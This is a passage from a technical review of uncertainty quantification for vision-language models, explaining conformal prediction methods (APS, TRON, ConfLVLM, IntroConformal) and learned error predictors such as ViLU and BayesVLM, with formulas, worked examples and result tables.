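Fillioux and colleagues tested the harder case by calibrating on ordinary ImageNet photographs and testing on four variants of ImageNet, including sketches, artistic renditions and photographs that classifiers find difficult. APS kept its coverage at or near the target for all models and variants, while LAC and RAPS fell below it for several. The drawback was that APS needed much larger sets, which grew most on the hardest images.

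APS probably held up because its sets grow when an unfamiliar drawing spreads a model's probability over many classes. The penalty in RAPS limits this growth, and LAC doesn't use a running total of class probabilities. But a sketch that the model confidently mislabels can still get a set containing only the wrong class, so the robustness of APS was observed on these datasets and no theorem guarantees it on others.

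On the difficult photographs, APS coverage was fairly close to the target for most classes, with fewer and fewer classes further below it. RAPS coverage was spread almost evenly from low to high across classes, so many classes were far below the target.

Tuning helps much less under such shifts. When the researchers tuned CLIP on 16 ImageNet images per class and tested it on the variants, LAC sets averaged 7.5 to 8.3 classes, compared with 7.7 without tuning. APS sets shrank from 19.2 classes to 16.4–18.5.

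### Newer methods for smaller sets

Three methods from 2026 are designed to shrink the sets without tuning the model. Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) developed the first, *LATA*, for medical VLMs. Like Conf-OT, it adjusts the model's probabilities for calibration and test images together. It links each image to the most similar ones and smooths the probabilities across these links. If a chest scan closely resembles several others that the model labels as pneumonia with high confidence, its probability of pneumonia rises.

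LATA also uses ViLU, the error predictor that works from embeddings, and then builds the sets with LAC, APS or RAPS. Bozorgtabar and colleagues aim for smaller sets and more even coverage across classes. The method needs a labelled calibration set and a pool of unlabelled test images, though the smoothing uses no labels. Training ViLU also requires labels, which should come from other images. If ViLU had learned from the calibration images, its estimates for them would be unusually good, which is the same problem as tuning CLIP on them.

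Localized conformal prediction changes the threshold instead of the probabilities. In *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) give each test image its own threshold, with more weight on the scores of similar calibration images. The threshold for a photo of a rose, for example, might depend mostly on other photos of roses. The method then corrects the level of the threshold to restore average coverage. It handles one test image at a time and needs no pool of unlabelled images.

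The obvious measure of similarity is the cosine between two image embeddings, c. Using it directly as the weight made the sets larger on most datasets. Across nine datasets with ViT-B/16 and a 90% target, ordinary LAC sets averaged 6.1 classes and the cosine-weighted ones 6.4. Cosines probably vary too little to single out the relevant images, since values of 0.9 and 0.7 give nearly the same weight. Fuchs and colleagues therefore pass the cosine through a steep S-shaped curve:

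H = (1 + exp(−m(1 − τ))) / (1 + exp(−m(c − τ)))

Here m sets the steepness and τ the midpoint. With m = 30 and τ = 0.9, an image with a cosine of 0.9 gets about 200 times the weight of one with 0.7. This weighting lowered the average LAC set size to 5.8 classes, about 5% below that of the ordinary method. The gains were larger and more consistent for a simpler score, the rank of the right class, which gives every image a set of the same size without the weighting.

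Fuchs and colleagues chose m and τ by cross-validation on the same 1,000 labelled images that set the threshold. Reusing the images this way mildly conflicts with the exchangeability assumption. The effect is probably small because there were only two parameters and 90 combinations, but the paper reports coverage by class rather than the overall coverage that would confirm this.

Local thresholds also did little for the classes that ordinary sets cover poorly. The average gap between class coverage and the target was almost unchanged. On the flower dataset, LAC sets contained the right answer for the worst-covered species about 0% of the time with ordinary thresholds and 1% with local ones.

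Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*. They ask GPT-4.1 to paraphrase each class description, then have CLIP rank the classes once for each version. Their nonconformity score, the r-value, is low for classes that stay near the top:

r = the smallest k/K for which Vₖ ≥ λₖ

K is the number of classes, Vₖ is the share of versions in which the class ranks among the top k, and λₖ is the share required at that level. Suppose there are 100 classes and λₖ is 80% for every k. If "husky" comes third in every version, its r-value is 0.03. If "wolf" comes first in half of the versions and fortieth in the rest, its r-value is 0.40, although its average score might be higher than the husky's.

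The guarantee holds because the paraphrases don't depend on the calibration labels. The method needs no unlabelled test images, and users only have to paraphrase the class descriptions once. Zeng and colleagues used between 250 and 1,500 labelled calibration images per dataset. The table gives CLIP's average set sizes at a 95% target.

| Dataset | One description | Scores averaged over paraphrases | r-value |
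|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.3 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet | 10.1 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 25.6 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| EuroSAT | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

On ImageNet, simply averaging the scores gives a reduction from 10.1 classes to 6.9, and the r-value gives a further reduction to 5.7. The paper highlights the total reduction of nearly half, but most of it comes from averaging, and averaging over several prompts is already common practice with CLIP.

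The benefit of r-values also shrinks as models improve. Among eight newer CLIP-type models on ImageNet, r-values cut the prediction sets of the least accurate model (65.6%) from 19.6 classes with one description to 13.0, but those of the most accurate (79.5%) only from 3.1 to 3.0. The most accurate model therefore gives much smaller sets with ordinary conformal prediction than the least accurate does with r-values.

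## Can conformal prediction control errors in free-form answers?

Conformal methods can limit errors in free-form answers. The limit applies to a set of sampled answers, a description from which software has removed the doubtful claims, or a system that sometimes declines to answer, rather than to the model's original answer. It is only as reliable as the judgments of which answers are right.

Split conformal prediction scores every option on a list and keeps those that score low enough. A question such as "What is the man holding?" has no such list. "An umbrella", "a black umbrella" and "he has an umbrella in his left hand" may all be right, and no software can score every possible sentence.

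### Answer frequency as a nonconformity score

One solution is to sample answers from the model and use them as the list. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, developed a method of this kind that requires only text access, and tested it on language models that can't process images. They sample 20 or 30 answers to each question and treat frequent answers as more likely to be right. The simplest nonconformity score for an answer is

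s = 1 − (the share of samples that give this answer)

In the earlier example of people waiting at a crossing, six of ten samples mean "three", three mean "four" and one means "two". These answers score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.75 gives a set containing "three" and "four".

Frequencies from so few samples are rough estimates of the model's probabilities. Su and colleagues calculate that it takes 9,604 samples to estimate a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The guarantee doesn't need this precision because conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores. But small samples produce many ties, and a threshold must keep or drop all tied answers together, which makes the sets larger.

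The method breaks ties by adding two terms to the score. One raises the score of every answer to a question when the samples disagree, and the other lowers the score of answers that resemble the most frequent one. At a 20% error rate on trivia questions, these terms reduced the average set size from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27.

When none of the sampled answers to a calibration question is right, the right answer gets an infinite score. If this happens for 30% of the calibration questions, the threshold for a 20% error rate is also infinite, so the set would have to include every possible sentence. Returning all the sampled answers would still miss the right one about 30% of the time. Su and colleagues therefore chose different error rates for different models and datasets. For Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model, the lowest error rate they report on a set of web questions is 57.5%.

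When the target is reachable, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets and new questions from the same source. It doesn't depend on an automatic grader, because an answer counts as right only if it matches the reference answer, ignoring capitalization, articles and punctuation. A correct answer in different words therefore counts as wrong.

### Calibrating the number of samples

TRON also calibrates how many answers to sample. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Sample then Identify*, designed it for models that process images or video, and it needs only text access. It uses two error rates, α for the sampling and β for the filtering:

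1. For each of n calibration questions, sample answers until one is right, and record how many this took.
2. Take the k-th smallest of these counts, with k as in split conformal prediction. Draw this many answers for every new question.
3. Group the answers by meaning and give each a score of one minus its frequency. Use the scores of the right answers to the calibration questions to set a threshold with error rate β.
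4. For a new question, keep the answers whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration questions need 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 12 samples. With α at 20%, the method takes the eighth-smallest count, which is 5, and draws that many answers for each new question.

The samples contain no right answer for at most a share α of new questions, and these count as misses. Filtering then loses the right answer for at most a share β of the remaining questions. The total miss rate is at most

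α + (1 − α)β = α + β − αβ

With both rates at 10%, this is 19%, so the guaranteed coverage is 81%. This coverage is again an average over calibration sets and new questions. It also depends on an automatic grader, an entailment model that classifies whether a sampled answer means the same as the reference answer.

Wang and colleagues require each calibration question to have a right answer among its samples, but some models never answer certain questions correctly. If a user keeps these questions and they make up more than a share α of the calibration set, no number of samples is enough. If the user discards them, the calibration set is easier than the questions the system will face, and the guarantee covers only questions that the model gets right at least occasionally. Consistent errors also increase the number of samples needed, since the right answer may appear only once in a hundred.

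Wang and colleagues tested TRON on eight models and four sets of questions about videos. With both error rates set to 10%, four open-weight models missed the right answer on 17.7% to 18.1% of the questions in Video-MME, a multiple-choice benchmark, just under the 19% limit. In a smaller test on 1,000 questions about images, GPT-4o and PandaGPT-13B also stayed close to the limit, sometimes slightly exceeding it.

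An 81% guarantee is not very demanding on the easier datasets. GPT-4o mini's most frequent answer was right about 86% of the time on both open-ended video datasets, so returning only that answer would have met the target. The prediction sets averaged 1.43 and 1.21 different answers.

### Removing doubtful claims

Sampling works poorly for long descriptions because one wrong detail can make an otherwise correct answer wrong. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan et al., 2025) describes ConfLVLM, which instead splits a single response into short claims. It gives each claim a support score, removes claims that score at or below a threshold, and merges the rest into a new response.

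Li and colleagues assign a loss of 3 to each claim in a VLM's description that invents or misidentifies an object, and a loss of 1 to claims with other errors, such as a wrong colour.

| Claim | Support score | Right? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bus is at the stop | 0.31 | Yes | 0 |
| Three people are waiting | 0.27 | Yes | 0 |
| The bus is red | 0.24 | No | 1 |
| It is daytime | 0.22 | Yes | 0 |
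| A dog is sitting by the bench | 0.18 | No | 3 |

The threshold must be at least 0.24 to remove both errors, but that also removes the correct claim that it is daytime. If the user tolerates a total loss of 1, a threshold of 0.18 is enough, and four claims remain.

ConfLVLM finds this lowest sufficient threshold for every calibration response and takes the k-th smallest, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. Suppose nine calibration responses need thresholds of 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.33. For an error rate of 20%, the method uses the eighth, 0.29. In a new response with the same scores as the example, only "A bus is at the stop" remains. A threshold of 0.24 would have been enough for this response, but the method must apply one threshold to all responses, including the difficult ones.

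Filtering guarantees that the remaining claims have a total loss within the user's tolerance in at least a share 1 − α of responses, on average over calibration sets and new images. With zero tolerance, those responses contain no wrong claims. If the filter removes every claim, the loss is zero, so an empty response counts as a success. Omissions don't count as errors either, so a chest X-ray report that leaves out a tumour can have a loss of zero.

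Li and colleagues tested ConfLVLM on 500 photographs, with an error rate of 10% and zero tolerance. They averaged the results over 50 random splits, each with 400 photographs for calibration and 100 for testing. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) reports how often ConfLVLM left an empty response for three of the models. The last column of the table divides the error rate after filtering by the share of responses that weren't empty, assuming that both figures describe the same tests.

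| Model | Responses with an error, before | After | Removed claims that were right | Empty responses | Non-empty responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 10.2% | 66% | 57% | 24% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 85.0% | 9.4% | 75% | 65% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 79.3% | 10.5% | 84% | 51% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.3% | 9.7% | 95% | – | – |

The error rate after filtering is close to the 10% target for all four models. But roughly one in four non-empty descriptions from LLaVA-1.5 contains an error.

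The detailed results show that the share of responses with at least one error fell from 87.8% to about 10%. The abstract describes these figures as the error rate of claims, but only about a third of LLaVA-1.5's individual claims were wrong.

Li and colleagues plot the share of claims removed but don't give exact figures. Their other results imply that the filter removed about 90% of LLaVA-1.5's claims and about 80% of GPT-4o mini's. Allowing a few errors preserves more of the text. With a tolerance of 3, half of the responses from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision kept at least four claims, while three quarters of the unfiltered responses had ten or more.

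The access needed depends on the support score. The best score for LLaVA-1.5 was the CLIP similarity between the claim and the image, which requires only text from the VLM. Specialised models similar to CLIP also gave the best scores for chest X-rays and invoices. The alternatives use the probability of the claim's tokens, computed with or without the image, which requires output-level access.

GPT-4o labelled which claims were wrong, so the guarantee strictly covers only errors that GPT-4o would label as errors. On 1,182 claims, its labels agreed well with those of two people (an intraclass correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). For the X-rays, GPT-4o compared each claim with a physician's report and labelled it wrong if the report didn't support it.

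### Calibrating when to abstain

For short answers, a user can also calibrate a threshold t for any of the uncertainty scores discussed so far, and the system abstains when the score is above t.

Conformal risk control applies to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises when the threshold becomes stricter. Here the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer, and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. If R(t) is the average loss on n calibration questions, the user chooses the most lenient threshold for which

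(n·R(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the new question, whose loss could be as high as 1. With 400 calibration questions and α at 10%, the threshold may admit at most 39 wrong answers. If the questions are exchangeable, the probability that the system answers a new question wrongly is then at most 10%.

That 10% is a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. If the system answers 300 of 1,000 questions and gets 90 wrong, its wrong answers make up 9% of all questions but 30% of the answers it gave. Conformal risk control can't directly limit the error rate among answers given, because a stricter threshold may remove a right answer and so raise that rate.

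Learn then Test works even when tightening the threshold sometimes raises the loss. The user lists possible thresholds and tests each on the calibration set for evidence that its true error rate is below the limit. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the tests become stricter as the list grows. The user then chooses the most lenient threshold that passes.

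The two methods also give different guarantees. Conformal risk control limits the average loss over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold whose average loss exceeds the limit. Learn then Test keeps the probability of this to at most a chosen value δ, such as 10%.

### Asking the model to check its own claims

IntroConformal applies Learn then Test to VLM descriptions. Its loss is the share of wrong claims among those that remain in a response, or zero if none remain. In the bus stop example, the loss is 2/5 before any filtering and 1/4 after the filter removes the claim about the dog. Removing the correct claim about daytime then raises it to 1/3. Because the loss can rise as more claims are removed, conformal risk control wouldn't work here, although Atabuzzaman and colleagues use that name for their method.

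The guaranteed limit in their experiments is 17%, although each test used a limit of 10%. With 400 calibration images and δ at 10%, a test of a single threshold needs a safety margin of

√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) = 0.054

Testing up to 20,000 thresholds together increases the margin to 0.124. The individual tests used the smaller margin, so the difference of 0.070 raises the guaranteed limit from 0.10 to 0.17. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also took the thresholds from the calibration scores, but the proof requires a list that doesn't depend on the calibration data. Fixing a list of 100 thresholds in advance would avoid this problem and lower the guaranteed limit to about 0.14.

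The paper overstates its guarantee when it says that at least 83% of the remaining claims are right on average, because empty responses count as having no errors. If half of the responses are empty, an overall average error rate of 17% allows 34% of the claims in the non-empty responses to be wrong on average.

The method's better support score comes from asking the same VLM, "Based on the image, is the following statement true?" The score is

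P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

This score takes one extra pass through the model per claim. It requires output-level access, so it can't be used with GPT-6 Astra or other models that don't return token probabilities. With text-only access, a user could ask the question several times and use the share of "Yes" replies instead, but Atabuzzaman and colleagues didn't test this. Their other score requires white-box access because it compares the model's hidden states in its last four layers with those in the eight layers before them.

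In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of three baseball players, and the filter removed claims that scored below 0.940. It removed the false claim that each player was holding a bat, which scored 0.619, and kept all four correct claims, which scored at least 0.947. For another photograph, the filter removed a correct claim about a wine glass because it scored 0.927.

Across nine combinations of model and task, the Yes–No score distinguished right claims from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.82. The AUROC was 0.51 to 0.66 for CLIP similarity and 0.49 to 0.58 for the hidden-state score.

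The better score left far fewer responses empty. On the 500 photographs from the ConfLVLM study, the share fell from 57% to 25% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 51% to 13% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. For two Qwen models, it fell from 42% and 30% to zero. The one exception among the nine combinations was LLaVA-1.5 describing birds, cars and dogs, where 78% of responses were empty, compared with 61% for ConfLVLM.

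The reported risks of IntroConformal and ConfLVLM are not comparable. For LLaVA-1.5, IntroConformal's 0.054 is the average share of wrong claims, while ConfLVLM's 0.102 is the share of responses with any error. In a separate comparison that uses the second measure for both, 91% of IntroConformal's responses and 90% of ConfLVLM's contained no errors or were empty. If a quarter of IntroConformal's responses were empty here too, about 12% of its non-empty responses contained an error, half the rate for ConfLVLM's non-empty responses. By the same rough calculation as before, the filter still removed nearly 80% of claims.

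This guarantee also depends on an automatic grader. The photographs came with GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-5.4 labelled the claims for the other two tasks. One person checked 372 of GPT-5.4's labels and agreed with 86% of them.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly reversing 15% of the calibration labels. The share of empty responses rose from 25% to 77%, while the average share of wrong claims fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%. Random labeling errors make the model look less accurate than it is, so the threshold becomes stricter. A grader that regularly overlooks a certain kind of error would make the model look more accurate than it is and loosen the threshold, so the true error rate could exceed the guaranteed limit.

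### Do methods without token probabilities work better?

*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviews 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models and compares the performance of 30 methods. It covers work up to early 2026. The manuscript is labelled "Article submitted to journal", so it may not have passed peer review.

The review divides methods by whether they use logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes its token probabilities. Methods without logits had smaller prediction sets on average and coverage closer to the target, although Ashby and colleagues had expected them to do worse. The gap between the two groups was larger for open-ended questions.

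The coverage result is of little use for judging which scores recognise errors better, since even random scores reach the target. The gap between measured coverage and the target depends mainly on ties, the number of calibration and test examples, and whether the method is conservative by design. Set size is more informative, but only if the methods use the same model, questions and error rate. The review's averages combine results from different tasks, datasets and error rates.

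Direct comparisons only partly support the finding. Su and colleagues ran their method and several logit-based ones on the same text-only models and questions. With Llama-2-13B on trivia questions at a 25% error rate, their sets averaged 1.43 answers, compared with 1.55 for the best logit-based method. On web questions, their sets were smaller at error rates of 40% and above, but at 35% they averaged 5.33 answers, compared with 4.54. Low error rates require the sets to include rare answers, and 20 or 30 samples are too few to rank rare answers well by frequency.

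Wang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to compare TRON with LAC, the standard score based on token probabilities, on Llama-3-8B, another text-only model. TRON's sets averaged 3.06 options with five samples, 2.93 with ten and 2.76 with twenty, while LAC's averaged 2.93. Frequencies can thus match token probabilities with ten answers per question and slightly improve on them with twenty. The test included only questions that the model answered correctly at least once in five samples, which may have favoured TRON.

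The IntroConformal results show that a VLM's token probabilities can be very useful for recognising errors, but that the probability of a particular wording is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. The probability of "Yes" beat CLIP similarity, which uses no token probabilities from the VLM, in all nine combinations. The average probability of the words in the claim itself did worse than CLIP similarity in four of them.

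Ashby and colleagues also report that conformal methods exceed their target coverage by more for VLMs than for text-only models, and almost never fall short of it. They don't claim to know why. Not every VLM method fits this pattern, since ConfLVLM's error rates of 9.4% to 10.5% are almost exactly on target. IntroConformal's average share of wrong claims was between 0.3% and 7.5%, far below its guaranteed limit of 17%, but its large safety margins would make it conservative with text-only models too. The review excludes CLIP and similar models, so the finding applies only to generative VLMs.

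## How does a learned error predictor such as ViLU work?

A learned error predictor is a second model, trained on labelled examples of a VLM's right and wrong answers to estimate whether a new answer is wrong. It uses these examples to build a better score, whereas conformal methods use labelled examples to set a threshold on an existing score. ViLU (Lafon et al., ICCV 2025) is an error predictor for CLIP and other contrastive VLMs. On ImageNet it has an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.808 for MCM, the score based on CLIP's top probability. But ViLU needs labelled images from the target task, and it loses most of its advantage on other kinds of images.

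### Predicting a classifier's loss

The first error predictors of this kind worked with ordinary image classifiers. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) started from a weakness of the top probability, which tends to be high even when the answer is wrong because it is by definition the highest of the class probabilities. The probability of the true class is a much better guide. If a classifier gives "husky" 0.6, "Eskimo dog" 0.3 and "wolf" 0.1, the top probability is 0.6 whichever label is correct, but the true-class probability is 0.6 if the dog is a husky and 0.3 if it is an Eskimo dog.

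With K classes, an answer is certainly right if the true class's probability is above 1/2, and certainly wrong if that probability is below 1/K. Between these values, the answer could be either right or wrong. That range is wide for 1,000 classes (0.001 to 0.5), although Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong answers in their tests on CIFAR-10.

The true class of a new image is unknown, so the error predictor, ConfidNet, learns to estimate the probability that the classifier gives it. ConfidNet is a five-layer network that takes the classifier's internal features as input, and training minimises the squared difference between its estimate and the actual probability. This amounts to predicting the classifier's loss, because the usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the true-class probability. In the example, the loss is 0.51 for the husky and 1.20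 for the Eskimo dog.

In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) wanted to build a predictor that people could download and use on new tasks without further training. They attached a small network to a frozen image classifier and trained it on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. Because the classifier was frozen, they could compute the image features once and store them, which cut the training time for one large model from 18 days to under two and a half hours.

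Their network learns only the order of the losses. If image 1 has a higher loss than image 2, the training objective for their scores u₁ and u₂ is

max(0, 0.1 − (u₁ − u₂))

so there is no penalty once u₁ exceeds u₂ by at least 0.1. (The formula in the paper has the sign reversed, which would teach the network the opposite order.) On twelve new datasets, Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether the score was higher for images whose nearest neighbour belonged to a different class. The AUROC was 0.758 on Caltech101 and 0.740 on pet breeds, not far below the 0.791 on ImageNet-21k itself. The method did poorly on only one dataset, photographs of house numbers.

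### Why the image alone is not enough

Kirchhof and colleagues found that their scores mainly measure how ambiguous an image is. Blurring an image, adding noise or covering part of it raised the scores. The scores were also higher for images that human annotators had given several labels or none (AUROC 0.701).

CLIP can also be wrong about a clear image, because its answer depends on the class names. Given a sharp photo of an American Eskimo dog and the class names "dog", "cat" and "car", it will almost certainly pick "dog". If the names include "American Eskimo dog" and "Siberian husky", it may pick the wrong breed. An error predictor that uses only the image must give the same score in both cases.

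If the class list never changes, an image-only predictor could in principle learn which images CLIP confuses, because the image embedding alone then determines CLIP's answer. But it would have to use training examples to learn where CLIP draws the boundary between every pair of similar classes. Lafon and colleagues tested their own version of such a predictor, which uses the same small network as ViLU but receives only the image embedding. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, its AUROC was 0.966, compared with 0.899 for MCM. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.787, slightly worse than MCM's.

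### How ViLU uses the candidate texts

ViLU takes the class names into account. It works in five steps:

1. CLIP embeds the image as a vector v and the K candidate texts as vectors t₁ to t_K. It picks the text closest to the image, whose embedding is t̂.
2. ViLU gives each candidate text a weight αⱼ that depends on how relevant it is to the image.
3. It combines the texts into one summary vector c, in which texts with higher weights count for more.
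4. It joins v, t̂ and c into one long vector.
5. A small network g with four layers turns this vector into a score between 0 and 1.

Steps 2 and 3 are called cross-attention:

αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ), where aⱼ = (W_Q v)·(W_K tⱼ)/√d

c = Σⱼ αⱼ W_V tⱼ

Here d is the length of the embeddings, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are matrices that ViLU learns. The score is

û = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(v, t̂, c)))

This attention belongs to ViLU and not to CLIP, so the method doesn't need to read anything inside the VLM.

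For the photo of the Eskimo dog, the weights might be 0.5 for "Siberian husky", 0.4 for "American Eskimo dog" and 0.1 for all the other candidate texts combined. The summary vector is then a mix of the two breeds. For an unmistakable husky, it would come almost entirely from "Siberian husky". The network can learn that predictions are often wrong when the summary is mixed. The weights sum to 1 however many candidate texts there are, so the same ViLU can handle ten classes or 1,000.

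### The weighted loss

ViLU learns directly from whether CLIP was right. Let y be 1 if CLIP's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a batch of B training images, the loss is

L = −(1/B) Σ [w·y·ln û + (1 − y)·ln(1 − û)]

with the weight

w = ln(1 + number right / number wrong)

If CLIP is right on 60 images and wrong on 40, the weight on each error is ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it is right on 90 and wrong on 10, the weight is ln 10, or 2.30, so each error counts for more when errors are rare. The weight doesn't fully balance errors and right answers. In the second case, the ten errors together count as much as 23 of the 90 right answers, and balancing them would take a weight of 9.

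Because of this weight, ViLU's score isn't a true probability of error. For an image with a real error probability of p, the loss is lowest when

û = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a weight of 2.30, ViLU would ideally give an image with a 10% chance of error a score of 0.20, and one with a 50% chance a score of 0.70. Lafon and colleagues call the scores well calibrated because they cluster near 1 for wrong answers and near 0 for right ones. This clustering shows good separation, but the metrics they use, AUROC and FPR95, don't measure calibration. A user who wants probabilities would need to recalibrate the scores on separate labelled images.

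### Does ViLU contain MCM?

Lafon and colleagues describe ViLU as a generalisation of MCM. Their argument is that the network g could learn to multiply the image embedding by the embedding of the chosen text:

g(v, t̂, c) = v·t̂

This is the cosine similarity between the image and CLIP's answer. It would need a minus sign to serve as an uncertainty score. MCM starts from the same similarity, but its softmax compares it with the similarities of all the other candidates.

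The special case is only the raw similarity, v·t̂, not MCM. Suppose there are two classes and the temperature is 0.01. If one image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.29 and another has 0.30 and 0.20, v·t̂ is 0.30 for both, but the MCM score is 0.27 for the first and nearly zero for the second.

The attention can supply the missing information. If its weights equal CLIP's probabilities and W_V leaves the texts unchanged, then v·c is the probability-weighted average of the similarities. The gap between v·t̂ and v·c is larger when a close rival has a substantial probability, as in the first image. ViLU could learn something like MCM this way, but it doesn't have to. Lafon and colleagues gave the network the MCM score as an extra input in their experiments on transfer to new datasets because this improved the results. This suggests that ViLU doesn't reliably learn the score by itself.

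### Results on familiar tasks

Lafon and colleagues tested ViLU on 13 labelled datasets, training a separate version on each dataset's training images. They also used three collections of captioned web images (CC3M, CC12M and LAION-400M). On these, CLIP had to pick each image's caption from the 1,024 in a batch. The table shows the AUROC for seven of the labelled datasets and the three collections. It includes BayesVLM, a method that needs no labels from the task (Baumann, Li and colleagues, *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, 2024).

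| Dataset | CLIP's accuracy | MCM | Image-only predictor | BayesVLM | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 0.899 | 0.966 | 0.926 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.6% | 0.827 | 0.803 | 0.870 | 0.915 |
| Caltech101 | 91.4% | 0.881 | 0.898 | 0.940 | 0.967 |
| Flowers102 | 64.0% | 0.866 | 0.905 | 0.873 | 0.987 |
| OxfordPets | 85.1% | 0.872 | 0.841 | 0.895 | 0.944 |
| Food101 | 78.9% | 0.864 | 0.827 | 0.878 | 0.948 |
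| ImageNet | 62.0% | 0.808 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.895 |
| CC3M | 58.8% | 0.839 | 0.693 | 0.871 | 0.914 |
| CC12M | 73.5% | 0.888 | 0.744 | 0.909 | 0.952 |
| LAION-400M | 90.5% | 0.917 | 0.802 | 0.951 | 0.973 |

ViLU came first on every dataset. Its FPR95 averaged 29.9% over the 13 labelled datasets, 40.7 percentage points below MCM's. The image-only predictor averaged 57.4% and BayesVLM 65.1%.

Of 1,000 ImageNet photos, CLIP labels about 620 correctly and 380 wrongly. If a user sets MCM's threshold to catch 95% of the errors, they can accept the remaining 197 answers, of which 19 are wrong (9.6%). With ViLU, they can accept 345 answers with the same number of errors (5.5%).

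The comparison with MCM and BayesVLM isn't entirely fair, because ViLU used thousands of labelled images from each task and they used none. The image-only predictor used the same labels as ViLU, so comparing those two is a better test of ViLU's design. ViLU's lead over the image-only predictor is largest on the caption collections, where the candidate texts change with every batch.

More candidate captions make errors harder to detect. On CC12M, raising the number from 128 to 32,768 lowered ViLU's AUROC from 0.969 to 0.911 and MCM's from 0.927 to 0.837. Some of these errors may not be real, since a large batch can contain several captions that fit the same image, and only the original counts as correct.

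ViLU's lead over MCM also depends on the VLM. On ImageNet, ViLU's AUROC was between 0.903 and 0.913 for four CLIP and SigLIP models larger or newer than the default one. (SigLIP is a contrastive VLM from Google, trained with a different loss from CLIP's.) MCM's AUROC rose from 0.810 for the smaller of these CLIP models to 0.868 for the larger SigLIP model, which reduced ViLU's lead from 0.093 to 0.045.

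### Which parts matter

To find out what each input contributes, Lafon and colleagues removed the chosen text, the attention summary or both. The table shows the AUROC.

| Inputs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.740 |
| Image and chosen text | 0.979 | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| Image and attention summary | 0.977 | 0.861 | 0.936 |
| All three | 0.983 | 0.895 | 0.952 |

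On ImageNet, most of the gain comes from the chosen text, and the attention adds only 0.007. This makes sense because the class list is fixed, so the network can learn each class's rivals from the training examples. On CC12M, every batch has new captions, so the network can take rivals into account only through the attention, and without it ViLU is no better than MCM.

The choice of training loss also affects performance. When Lafon and colleagues trained the same network to predict CLIP's loss with a squared error, as ConfidNet does, its AUROC on ImageNet was 0.848. Training it instead to predict whether CLIP was right or wrong raised the AUROC to 0.886, and adding the weighting raised it further to 0.895.

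Predicting right or wrong may not be the best choice for every model. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a thesis on ConfidNet, reports that the true-class probability works better as a training target when there are very few errors to learn from. This probability varies from image to image, so even right answers show how close the classifier came to an error. CLIP was wrong on 38% of the ImageNet photos, which gave ViLU plenty of errors to learn from, but a VLM that is right 99% of the time would provide far fewer.

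ViLU needs about 2.5% of ImageNet's training set to beat MCM on FPR95, which is still some 32,000 labelled images, or 32 per class. For EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, an even smaller share was enough.

### Uncertainty without labels

BayesVLM estimates uncertainty from CLIP's weights instead of learning from CLIP's errors. The training data doesn't determine those weights exactly, so slightly different weights would have fitted the data almost as well. If those other weights would give an image a noticeably different embedding, CLIP's answer is less certain.

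Considering every weight in the model would take far too much computation. Baumann and colleagues therefore consider only the last layer of each encoder, a matrix that converts the encoder's features into the final embedding. They proceed as follows:

1. Treat the values in each matrix as uncertain, with a normal distribution centred on the trained values. This is a Laplace approximation.
2. Estimate the width of the distribution from image-text pairs. If small changes to the matrix would make CLIP's training loss much worse, the distribution is narrow.
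3. For a new image, compute the mean and variance of its embedding, and do the same for each class name.
4. Compute the mean and variance of each cosine similarity, and from these the class probabilities.

If μ and σ² are the means and variances of the numbers in the image embedding, and ν and ρ² are those for the text embedding, the expected similarity is approximately

Σᵢ μᵢνᵢ / (√Σᵢ(μᵢ² + σᵢ²) · √Σᵢ(νᵢ² + ρᵢ²))

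Without the variances, this is the ordinary cosine similarity. Higher variances increase the denominator, which lowers the similarity. For example, if the squared means of the image embedding add up to 1 and its variances add up to 0.21, a similarity of 0.30 falls to about 0.27.

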